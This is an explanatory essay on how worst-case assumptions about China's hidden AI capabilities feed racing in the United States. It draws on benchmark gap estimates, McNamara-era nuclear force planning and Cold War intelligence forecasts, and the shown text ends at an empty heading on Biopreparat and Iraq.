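# Worst-case assumptions about rivals' hidden AI capabilities and how they drive racing

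## What it means to assume the worst about a rival's AI

A state or company competing in artificial intelligence (AI) never sees everything its rival has. It sees the models the rival releases, some of the chips the rival buys and whatever the rival's engineers publish, and it has to guess the rest. A planner who makes a *worst-case assumption* takes the most dangerous estimate that still seems plausible and plans as if it were true. In AI, planners who reason this way usually conclude that they should go faster, or at least that they cannot risk slowing down.

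In the second half of 2026 this reasoning became part of a dispute in the United States over *pacing*, or deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. Some advocates of pacing run the companies that would have to slow down. One is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, though he holds that the size of the American lead over China limits how much slowing is possible. Opponents say that China would not slow down.

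That objection contains two separate worries. One is that the US lead over China is short. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, put it at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes his conclusion that "every month counts". The other is that the published numbers are missing something. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI who is critical of this line of argument, describes people who accept that China looks behind on tests and then ask whether it has a "secret advantage". She traces this fear partly to the shock of January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Better testing could confirm or relieve the worry about a short lead, but it can do very little about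 the worry over a secret advantage, because testers can only test what China has released.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given moment. A model can lose that status quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from third in the world on one index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

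*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which differ so much in performance that counting them is a poor way to measure compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs at most 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the workload. On paper, a thousand Rubin chips would match about twenty thousand Ascends. Analysts therefore convert chips into *H100-equivalents*, using the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2022, as the unit. A chip with half the H100's performance counts as 0.5.

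A model's *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's service. Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models and most leading American companies do not, so Chinese models are unusually easy to examine once they are released.

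A country's *lead* is the time a rival would need to match its best current model. Published estimates usually measure instead how long ago American models scored what the best Chinese models score now. The two measures are equal only if China makes the same progress at the speed America did and the best American model is already public.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates available in December 2026 put the best Chinese models six to seven months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single index, found that from 2023 to December 2025 every frontier model came from the United States and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. A newer Epoch comparison, which Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026, put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese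 company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the leading American model at that point was the newer Claude Fable 5.2 with 65 points, and the leading Chinese model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 47. Part of that gap comes from tests the firm recently added, on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. The nine-month gap in the Tom's Hardware headline assumes that American companies manage to cut off *distillation*, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

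Some measurements give a much smaller gap. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models only 3% behind on a benchmark called LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year, with a DeepSeek model scoring 81.1 and Anthropic's best scoring 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). A percentage on one test is hard to convert into months, and only three of the fifteen highest-ranked models were Chinese, so this seems weaker evidence than an index built from many tests. The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found open-weight models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions developers cannot look up. The gap varies even on Epoch AI's own index, where the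 best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four months in data from January to May 2026.

The true American lead may also be longer than release dates suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, points out that Epoch dates models by public release, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months and Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The article therefore adds about two months to the American lead, which is its author's rough personal estimate. Still, it means that the best-documented case of unreleased AI capability is currently American.

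### Four things a rival could hide

A *hidden capability* is something a rival has but does not disclose, such as chips, computing sites, research methods or trained models. Outsiders are much more likely to notice some of these than others.

Chips are easiest to count near the factory. Very few companies can make advanced ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced machines for making them, so analysts can work out from the supply side roughly how many a country could have. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at about 16 times China's. Estimates become less certain after the chips leave the factory. In one case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on top chips with those of an invented brand, and their network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Analysts can sometimes detect such flows indirectly. When Malaysia began to require export permits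 for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, which gives some idea of what had been passing through. Rented chips are harder to follow, because a Chinese company that rents time in a Malaysian data centre imports nothing for customs to record.

Computing sites are probably the hardest of the four to conceal. A site large enough to train a frontier model needs big buildings, a heavy power supply and cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph, and its construction produces paperwork. *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, describes a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese government documents, construction contracts and investment plans. Reuters identified over $3.2 billion worth of computing projects that call for Nvidia chips under American export restrictions, including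 an $873 million facility in Fujian province. Some of these sites do not exist yet, so the documents are better evidence of Chinese plans than of existing computing capacity.

An observer who finds a site still does not know what goes on inside it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe address this problem in a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. They argue that nuclear programmes use distinctive facilities that inspectors can recognise, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets.

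A research method leaves much less to observe. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the compute, the discovery can stay in a code repository and in the heads of a small team. Outsiders will typically learn of it when the company publishes, when a team member changes jobs, or when the company releases a model that looks too good for the chips it owns. But methods are also hard to keep secret. ChinaTalk lists blog posts, espionage and talk at San Francisco house parties among the routes by which American techniques reach Chinese companies, and notes that Chinese efficiency advances spill over to American companies as well.

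A trained model is physically a file. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. Each carried 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, because sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. According to 80,000 Hours, they planned to train their model there and fly home with it. Nobody outside a company can assess a model like that until the company releases it or uses it somewhere visible. The *deployment lag* is the time between when a developer has a capability and when outsiders can observe it.

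But the four are connected, which limits what a rival can hide. Training a frontier model takes many chips, owned or rented, running together for a long time. An analyst with a good count of the chips and sites therefore has a rough ceiling on the secret models. The largest remaining uncertainty is how far an unknown method could raise that ceiling.

### Three ways to use an uncertain estimate

Analysts can only estimate a rival's hidden AI capabilities as a range of possibilities. Planners can treat that range in quite different ways, and their choice matters a lot, as an invented example shows.

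Suppose country A leads country B in AI, and tests of released models put B eight months behind. A's analysts think there is a 70% chance that this estimate is right, a 25% chance that B has hidden enough chips to catch up in five months, and a 5% chance that B has an unreleased model and is only one month behind. A's government is considering a six-month slowdown for safety work. For simplicity, assume that B continues at its present speed, so each month of slowdown shortens A's lead by one month.

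A government that uses its *best guess* averages the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and gets 0.70 × 8 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 6.9 months. The six-month slowdown is shorter than that, so the government goes ahead, accepting a 30% chance that B overtakes it before the six months are up.

A government that adds a *safety margin* first decides how much risk it will accept. If it accepts a 5% chance of being overtaken, it can plan on a lead of five months and approve a slowdown slightly shorter than that.

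A government that plans for the *worst case* uses the one-month figure, so it rejects the six-month plan and almost any other slowdown worth having.

Suppose A's analysts find evidence that cuts the chance of the unreleased model from 5% to 0.5% and raises the chance that B is hiding nothing by the same amount. The best guess rises to 7.2 months. A cautious government that tolerates only a 1% risk, and had therefore also been planning on one month, can now plan on five. The worst-case government still plans on one month, because the bad possibility is still on its list. Only evidence that rules out that possibility would change its plan, and such evidence is very rare when the thing in question is hidden. Conversely, anyone who adds a worse possibility to the list changes the plan, however unlikely that possibility is.

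A government that plans on the worst case acts as though that case were certain, often while privately believing its best guess. Taking the worst case seriously is different. If being overtaken would be a catastrophe, a government can give a worst case with a 5% probability a great deal of weight, for instance by keeping a generous safety margin, while still treating the probability as 5%.

The worst case also depends on which danger the planner has in mind. By the same logic, a government that assumed the worst about the safety of its own models would slow down.

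The example assumes that B carries on at its old speed, but this is disputed in the case of China. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. The size of that gap depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown and how much draws on American chips, models and training materials. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow America's lead.

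### From an estimate to the rival's response

A worst-case assumption affects a race in stages. First, somebody makes an *estimate* of what the rival may be hiding. The estimate then passes through officials, executives, lobbyists and journalists before it reaches the people who decide, and *distortion* can occur on the way. Sometimes this is *threat inflation*, which means presenting a threat as greater than the available evidence supports. Sometimes people reduce a range with a long tail to a single alarming number because it is easier to repeat. The people in charge then make a *decision* to speed up or to refuse to slow down. The last stage is the *rival's response*, which depends on what the rival can see of the decision and how it explains what it sees.

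In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, and that the fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could prompt a preventive attack even if no such advantage is technically possible. Other contributors disagree about the remedy. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger lies in a long, murky period before anyone reaches artificial general intelligence (AI that performs a broad range of tasks at least as well as people do), so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the speed is itself the danger, because competitors under pressure cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's remedy depends on openness, but a government that fears a rival's hidden capabilities has some reason to hide its own work.

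In the invented example, A's government plans as if its lead were one month, cancels the slowdown and orders more chips. B's analysts see the order but not the 5% estimate behind it. The worst explanation they find plausible is that A is seeking a permanent lead. If B's government plans for that, it will move money into an unannounced programme, which raises the chance that B has the hidden model above the 5% that A's analysts gave it.

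## Planning on capabilities rather than intentions

When B's analysts in the invented example see A order more chips, they have to guess why. Military planners have long had a way round this problem, which is to set the rival's motives aside and prepare for what the rival could do. People who want to plan around a hidden Chinese AI lead are applying this rule, *capabilities over intentions*, often without naming it. The argument for it goes like this:

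1. Outsiders cannot observe what a rival's leaders intend, and the leaders may not have decided yet.
2. Intentions can change within weeks, because of a crisis or a new leader.
3. Weapons take years to build, for the rival and for oneself.
4. A government that waits for signs of hostility will therefore start building too late.
5. So it should prepare for what the rival could do, whatever the rival seems to want.

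The argument for planning on capabilities rather than intentions is a good reason to start preparing early. It is a much weaker reason for any particular amount of preparation, because a rival could in principle do almost anything, and somebody has to decide which possibilities to plan for.

### McNamara's "worst plausible case"

In *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), a speech about US and Soviet nuclear weapons, US defence secretary Robert McNamara said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case, and having the ability to cope with it". He wanted conservative estimates of the enemy's intentions as well as its capabilities, which meant assuming bad intentions. Later in the speech, he said he thought the Soviet Union was probably not trying to acquire a *first-strike capability*, the ability to destroy an enemy's retaliatory forces in one attack. He called the question "in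 a sense" irrelevant, because the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate either way.

McNamara was planning for *assured destruction*, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. He said that 400 typical American warheads would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, and that the American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200. A planner with a fixed target like this can assume very bad things about the enemy and still arrive at a finite number of missiles.

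Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) reprints part of a December 1962 conversation in which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, double it and buy that. By 1965 his department had a more careful method. It started with the intelligence agencies' joint forecast and then added a harsher case, which officials called the "higher than expected" threat and later the "greater-than-expected" threat.

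McNamara explained the method to President Johnson in a draft memorandum, *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965). His staff had studied threats beyond the official forecast because recent American progress would be dangerous if the Soviets duplicated it. He worried that the Soviets might combine *MIRVs*, missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target, with a missile defence. The MIRVs could destroy American missiles in their silos, and the defence could stop many of the survivors. He did not think this likely, but the Soviets had the technical ability to do it within ten years. The Pentagon therefore based its picture of what the enemy might have partly on what American engineers had just achieved. Similarly, people at an American AI company that is holding back a strong model can easily imagine a Chinese company doing the same.

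A year later, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara treated Soviet MIRVs combined with an extensive missile defence as the worst case worth hedging against. He thought more extreme threats were possible but so unlikely, given Soviet technology and the cost, that they justified no further action. He estimated that even the case he did hedge against would cost the Soviets about $30 billion over five years, raising their spending on strategic forces by roughly 40%. Few claims about secret Chinese AI programmes limit the worst case by what it would cost.

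### Why a careful planner might follow the rule

The best defence of the rule is based on lead times. In November 1965, McNamara's department expected Poseidon, the new submarine missile it was developing, to be available in August 1970, nearly five years later. McNamara also thought that American intelligence might see no sign of Soviet MIRVs until about three years before the Soviets had them in significant numbers. In that case, waiting for evidence would have made Poseidon almost two years late. In general, a government has to act before it has evidence if its response time is longer than its warning time, but otherwise it can wait.

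The other argument for planning on capabilities is that overestimating a rival wastes money, while underestimating one may mean losing a war. If preparing costs C, being caught unprepared causes a loss of L, and the danger has probability p, then preparing is worth it when p × L is greater than C, assuming that preparation works. If L is 100 times C, a probability just above 1% is enough.

The extra margin did pay off at least once. In another *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, this one about the Nike-X missile defence system, he compared two forecasts of Soviet missiles for mid-1968. In November 1965 the intelligence agencies had expected 100 to 110 large SS-9 missiles and 200 to 250 small SS-11s. A year later they expected 130 to 140 and 320 to 400. The Soviets were building faster than the official forecast but no faster than the "higher than expected"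 case, on which McNamara had based the American programme. A best-guess planner would have been caught short. (Other forecasts missed in the opposite direction, such as the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, which McNamara found on taking office to be "exactly the reverse" of what people had believed, according to WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*.)

McNamara also kept many of his precautions cheap. One hedge was a fleet of missile ships disguised as merchant vessels. Spending about $86 million on the parts that took longest to make would have kept the option open, while ten ships would have cost $1.4 billion. He listed several hedges like this and concluded that there was no need to commit to any of them yet. His successor, Clifford, took the same position in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Clifford to President Johnson* (1968). He wrote that existing forces were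 more than adequate against the expected Soviet threat and that the programme provided "options" against the greater one.

He planned for the worst with some forces but not others. Retaliatory forces had to work under nearly all conditions, while forces meant to limit damage to American cities had to insure against only the most probable risks. He rejected a heavy missile defence of the cities partly because he expected the Soviets to respond with more missiles.

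### A capability is also an estimate

Planners who relied on capabilities to avoid guessing at a rival's intentions often had to guess at the capabilities too. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo notes that disputes over Soviet military capabilities dominated the American debate about the Soviet threat throughout the Cold War, which would be odd if capabilities could simply be counted. A declassified American study in the National Security Archive lists basic facts that experts could estimate only within wide ranges, including the hardness of missile silos and the accuracy of missiles. The study predicted that the ranges would widen, because information about quality is harder to get than information about numbers. AI analysts are in a similar position, since chips are easier to count than research methods are to assess.

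Analysts could sometimes see the hardware and still not know what it was for. In the 1960s the Soviets built a line of missile sites across the north-western approaches to their country. Some American analysts thought the system was for shooting down aircraft, others thought it could also stop ballistic missiles, and McNamara admitted that they knew very little about the interceptor. Observers today can likewise see a large Chinese data centre without knowing what it is for.

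A further problem is that forecasts of future capabilities depend on what the rival decides to build. In the Nike-X memorandum, McNamara forecast 800 to 1,100 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1971, with the high end if Moscow chose to match American numbers and the low end if it preferred quality. He also assumed that the Soviets would have some sort of missile defence around their major cities by the early 1970s, partly because of their past "predilections" for defensive systems. Both estimates of capabilities included judgments about Soviet intentions.

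Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, writes in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that capabilities received nearly all the collection and analysis. He adds that analysts still constantly made judgments about Soviet intentions, but more often by assumption than explicitly, and that some of the assumptions were worst-case. Focusing on capabilities thus seems merely to leave guesses about intentions unchecked. The older professional standard was more sensible. The CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* cites an army field manual under which an intelligence officer should report what the enemy can do and, where the information allows, how likely the enemy is to do each thing.

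The rule of planning on capabilities rather than intentions works especially badly for hidden AI capabilities, because whether they exist depends on intentions. China has an unreleased model far ahead of its public ones only if some company or ministry chose to train it and withhold it. ChinaTalk has observed that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out. This is evidence about habits and motives, and a planner who refuses such evidence on principle will estimate the capability less accurately.

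### How safety margins multiply

Suppose a government wants to know how much compute a rival could put into one secret training run. One analyst estimates the number of chips, another the share the rival could spare, and a third how much more the rival gets out of each chip through unpublished methods. Their best guesses are 100,000 H100-equivalents, 50% and no advantage, which gives 50,000.

Each of the three analysts, wanting to be safe, reports a figure 30% above their best guess. The government multiplies 130,000 by 65% by 1.3 and gets about 110,000. This is about 2.2 times the combined best guess (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), although no analyst added more than 30%. If a minister then follows McNamara's 1962 advice and doubles the figure, the government is planning on about 4.4 times the combined best guess.

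The true value is also much less likely to be as high as the combined figure than it looks. If each analyst picked a number with only a 10% chance of being exceeded, and their errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios), the true combined value has only about a 1.3% chance of exceeding 110,000. For an overall risk of 10%, the government would need to add a margin of about 57% to the combined best guess, which gives roughly 79,000. It can calculate that margin only if the analysts pass on their best guesses along with their own margins.

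This assumes that the errors in the three estimates are independent. If one well-run concealment programme were hiding both chips and research methods, all three estimates would be too low at once. If the errors were perfectly correlated, 110,000 would be the correct 10% figure. An analyst who suspects coordinated deception therefore has some reason to stack margins, and should state that reason.

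Pessimistic inputs had a large effect on the real American missile force. The Pentagon's definition of assured destruction, which officials discussed in the State Department's *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963), already required success "under pessimistic assumptions and adverse conditions". That December Kermit Gordon, the president's budget director, attached a table to a note for Johnson, the *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. The target was to be able to kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 50% of Soviet industry. Some of the results, for the end of fiscal year 1969, were:

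| Minuteman missiles | Expected factors: deaths / industry destroyed | Pessimistic factors: deaths / industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 57% | 17% / 30% |
| 1,000 | 70% / 87% | 30% / 51% |
| 1,400 | 72% / 90% | 33% / 54% |

The other American forces met the target without any Minuteman missiles under expected factors, but under pessimistic factors the target required 1,000 of them, the number the United States later deployed. Whether that was wise depends on how likely all the pessimistic factors were to hold at once, which the table does not show.

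### Treating a small chance as a certainty

The Pentagon revived the language of capabilities in its Quadrennial Defense Review of September 2001, but with a different meaning. The Soviet Union was gone, and the review argued that planners should think about how a future adversary might fight rather than who it would be. Applied to AI, this *capabilities-based planning* would mean preparing for, say, automated attacks on power grids from any source. That might call for better defences more than a longer lead over China.

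The "one percent doctrine" is closer to the worst-case assumption. The journalist Ron Suskind attributed it to Vice President Dick Cheney in a 2006 book of that name. In Suskind's account, Cheney held after the September 11 attacks that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though it were certain. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack easily justifies an investigation, but it does not justify every response that certainty would, because p × L still has to exceed C, and the cost of a war or an arms race is enormous.

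The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, objects to treating a possible threat as a certain one. *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005), a conference paper, revisits Garthoff's 1978 list of ten common fallacies about Soviet intentions and warns that measures suited to the worst case may be useless or seriously harmful if the real threat is smaller. An AI company that skips months of safety testing to beat a suspected secret Chinese model takes a real risk, whether or not the model exists.

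### Which worst case Chorev and Predd mean

The worst case in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, by RAND researchers Matan Chorev and Joel Predd (2025), is a geopolitical crisis, driven by AI, for which Washington has no plan, although the title sounds like an endorsement of worst-case assumptions about rivals' capabilities. They compare such a crisis to the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In each case, they argue, policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but failed to plan for the most difficult form those trends might take.

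Chorev and Predd's argument does not require China to be hiding anything. They say that nobody can know exactly how AI will develop and that officials should weigh competing strategies "with humility and caution". They want Washington to prepare for policy trade-offs and take practical steps now, including reducing risks and strengthening American competitiveness. A reader could accept all of this and still support a slowdown, provided that somebody had planned for what to do if it went wrong. Citing the title as a reason to assume a secret Chinese lead confuses two different worst cases.

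### When the capability is a file

McNamara could count on some warning because the Soviets would have needed years to produce and install a missile force, even after a successful test. The owner of a trained AI model can copy it in hours or days and run as many copies as the available chips allow, which removes nearly all of the delay between having the capability and using it at scale.

The warning therefore has to come earlier, while the rival is gathering chips and power. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that a project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would need so much compute that a rival monitoring energy use would notice it, and that rivals would also track the movements of well-known researchers. This seems right for very large projects, but new training methods seem much harder to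 detect in these ways.

Software shortens the response time too. A government or company that already has a strong model in reserve can deploy it in days, while one that must train a new model needs months, and one that must first build the data centre may need years. McNamara's habit of buying options carries over best here. A slowdown that kept the chips installed and the research teams together would be quick to reverse, so its supporters could begin it and wait for better evidence about China. They would need much more confidence in advance if the slowdown scattered the teams.

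Because models can be copied, the worst case also includes theft. Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, whereas the Soviets could steal a missile design but still had to build the missiles. A rival might therefore be hiding a copy of one's own best model. Speeding up doesn't reduce that risk and gives the rival a better model to steal, so the natural precaution is better security.

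The idea of having enough does not carry over from missiles to AI. In Gordon's table, going from 1,000 missiles to 1,400 raised expected deaths by only two percentage points, and McNamara could stop buying because he had a target and had met it. Simply staying ahead provides no such target, because any improvement in the rival's imagined position calls for an equal improvement in one's own. Planners could set one by asking for something more specific, such as models good enough to find and fix weaknesses in their own country's networks before an attacker does. The size of China's hidden capability would then matter only if it were enough to defeat those defences.

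## How past estimates of hidden weapons programmes turned out

A planner who prepares for the worst plausible case needs some idea of how often such cases have been real. American officials spent much of the twentieth century estimating weapons programmes they could not see, and enough of their papers are now public to check many of the estimates. They overestimated some programmes and underestimated others, sometimes in the same country in the same year.

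### The German bomb and the Soviet bomb

In 1939 there were good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. Two chemists in Berlin had just discovered nuclear fission, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Nobody in Britain or America knew how far the work had gone. The United States spent about $2 billion building its own bomb in the Manhattan Project, largely because its scientists thought they might be behind Germany.

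The Allies were in fact far ahead of Germany in developing an atomic bomb. In late 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe, reached Strasbourg and read the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The papers showed that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. In the spring of 1945 the team found the last German experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a rock cellar in Haigerloch.

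A review in War on the Rocks of Vince Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies* counts the German case as an intelligence success, because the Americans correctly concluded that Germany was well behind. But the conclusion came too late to change much, since the factories were already running and few people wanted to stop. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany surrendered, and the United States used the bombs on Japan. Albert Einstein had signed the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about the danger, and his fear was reasonable on the evidence of the time. In 1947 he told Newsweek that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes this remark as an example of uncertainty about a rival driving a race.

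American officials then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. Houghton collects their forecasts in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never build one. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. Groves had believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and the industry to process it, and he did not know that Soviet spies had been working inside his project. Washington learned of the test from radioactive dust that an American aircraft collected over the Pacific, and within five months Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

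According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton attributes the two results to Groves's control of the whole intelligence effort against Germany, while the effort against the Soviet Union was less centralised. The Allied occupation of Germany probably mattered at least as much, because it let the Alsos team enter the laboratories.

After misjudging the date of the first Soviet bomb, the agencies overestimated the stockpile. In August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviets had 25 atomic bombs they could use against the United States. According to Garthoff's history for the CIA, the Soviets had no ready weapons that year.

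### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Between 1955 and 1957, US intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would build 700 to 800 heavy bombers. It never fielded more than about 150, plus 50 that it used as refuelling tankers. Analysts knew little about Soviet aircraft production, so they relied on assumptions about what Soviet planners must need. In 1954 they predicted that the Soviets would have 850 tankers by 1959, reasoning that they would want a large fleet to help their bombers reach America. The Soviets acquired about 70. Meanwhile, the perceived "bomber gap" caused a public outcry, and Congress gave the Air Force more money than President Eisenhower asked for. The perceived gap disappeared by 1958, after U-2 spy planes had photographed the factories.

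From 1954 to early 1957, US intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to be operational in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Later in 1957 the Soviets tested such a missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have up to 500 missiles in place by mid-1961, but they actually had four.

US intelligence analysts had little evidence about Soviet intercontinental missiles and disagreed sharply over what it meant. During 1958 and 1959 the Soviets stopped testing the missiles for a long stretch. Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the Soviets had technical problems, and they were right. Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961. By then the United States had sped up its own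 Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes, and John F. Kennedy had used the "missile gap" in his election campaign.

The later suspicion that missile sites in the north-western Soviet Union could stop ballistic missiles was also wrong, and it helped justify American MIRVs.

### Wohlstetter's objection

By the early 1970s, many critics of the arms race believed that the United States always overestimated the Soviets. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, thought this was a myth and tested it in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He collected 51 long-range predictions of Soviet intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles, heavy bombers and medium bombers from the annual reports of US defence secretaries between 1962 and 1972. Most predictions were ranges, so he compared the low end, the middle and the high end with what the Soviets had deployed.

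The low end of the predicted range was never too high, and the middle was too high in only two of the 51 cases. The high end was too low in 42, although the defence secretary had assured Congress that it was above the highest figure in the intelligence agencies' estimates. For intercontinental missiles, the middle prediction averaged 67% of the actual number, but this makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the missiles already existed when the predictions were made. Wohlstetter therefore also compared predicted with actual growth, and found that the number of intercontinental missiles had grown three times as much as the middle prediction.

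Wohlstetter offers two explanations. One is that the missile gap had embarrassed the forecasters, who then leaned the other way. The other is that they assumed the Soviets shared the American idea that a country needs only enough missiles to destroy some of its enemy's cities. Garthoff, who disagrees with Wohlstetter about much else in the Cold War, describes the same error in his CIA chapter. In 1964 the agencies predicted that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, on the theory that this would be enough to deter an attack, but the Soviets had 1,371. Garthoff finds the theory hard to understand, since the United States also mainly wanted deterrence and had decided to build more than 1,000.

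Even during the missile gap, American analysts underestimated other Soviet weapons. In February 1960 they expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which threatened Europe and Asia rather than the United States, but the force reached 709. Wohlstetter calculates that the underestimate of shorter-range missiles roughly cancelled the overestimate of intercontinental ones. The analysts expected the Soviets to care most about attacking America, but the Soviets gave priority to the American and allied forces closest to them.

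His evidence refutes the claim that the United States always overestimated, but it is weaker evidence that underestimates are normal. The 51 predictions came from one department and covered only four forces, so they are much closer to one long mistake than to 51 separate ones. They also started just after the missile gap turned out not to exist, when forecasters had the strongest reason to avoid exaggerating.

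### Team B and the return of overestimates

The low forecasts of the 1960s did lasting damage to the CIA's reputation among people who feared the Soviet Union. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, agreed to let an outside panel, *Team B*, look at the same secret data as the official analysts and write a competing estimate. The panel took a more suspicious view of Soviet aims than the official analysts did, as the people who proposed the exercise had wanted.

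Team B predicted that the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and expected a mobile missile defence that never appeared. When American intelligence found no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without sound, Team B took the lack of evidence as grounds for concern.

Garthoff thinks that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He is defending his former employer, but the Backfire numbers do not depend on his opinion. He concedes that the official analysts also did badly over the same period. They overestimated the pace of Soviet missile and bomber modernisation every year from 1974 to 1986. In the late 1970s they also concluded, from Soviet tests and not from Team B's arguments, that Soviet missiles were accurate enough to threaten American missiles in their silos. Politicians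 worried about this "window of vulnerability" for several years before the agencies withdrew the estimate.

In 1982, CIA analysts noticed that forecasts for individual Soviet weapons could each look reasonable while the total was far more than the Soviets were likely to pay for, because small margins in each forecast added up. In 1986 the analysts proposed a footnote explaining the problem, but it was left out of the official estimate.

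The forecasts below come from Garthoff's chapter, except for the date of the Soviet bomb, which comes from Houghton.

| What officials tried to predict | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | 1953 (agencies, late 1940s) | 1949 | 4 years too late |
| Soviet heavy bombers | 700–800 (1955–57) | at most 150 | about 5 times too high |
| Soviet tankers by 1959 | 850 (1954) | about 70 | 12 times too high |
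| Soviet medium bombers | about 700 by 1958, then steady (1954–57) | over 1,400 by 1960 | less than half |
| Intercontinental missiles, mid-1961 | up to 500 (December 1957) | 4 | 125 times too high |
| Intercontinental missiles, mid-1964 | up to 950 (Air Force, December 1960) | 209 | 4.5 times too high |
| Shorter-range missile launchers, full force | 250 (February 1960) | 709 | about a third |
| Intercontinental missiles, mid-1970 | 400–700 (October 1964) | 1,371 | half at most |
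| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 (Team B, 1976) | 235 | 2 times too high |

The worst overestimates were several times too high, and one was far worse. The underestimates in the table were too low by a factor of two or three. The difference is partly arithmetic, because a forecast of a small force can be too high by many weapons but too low by only a few.

### Biopreparat and Iraq

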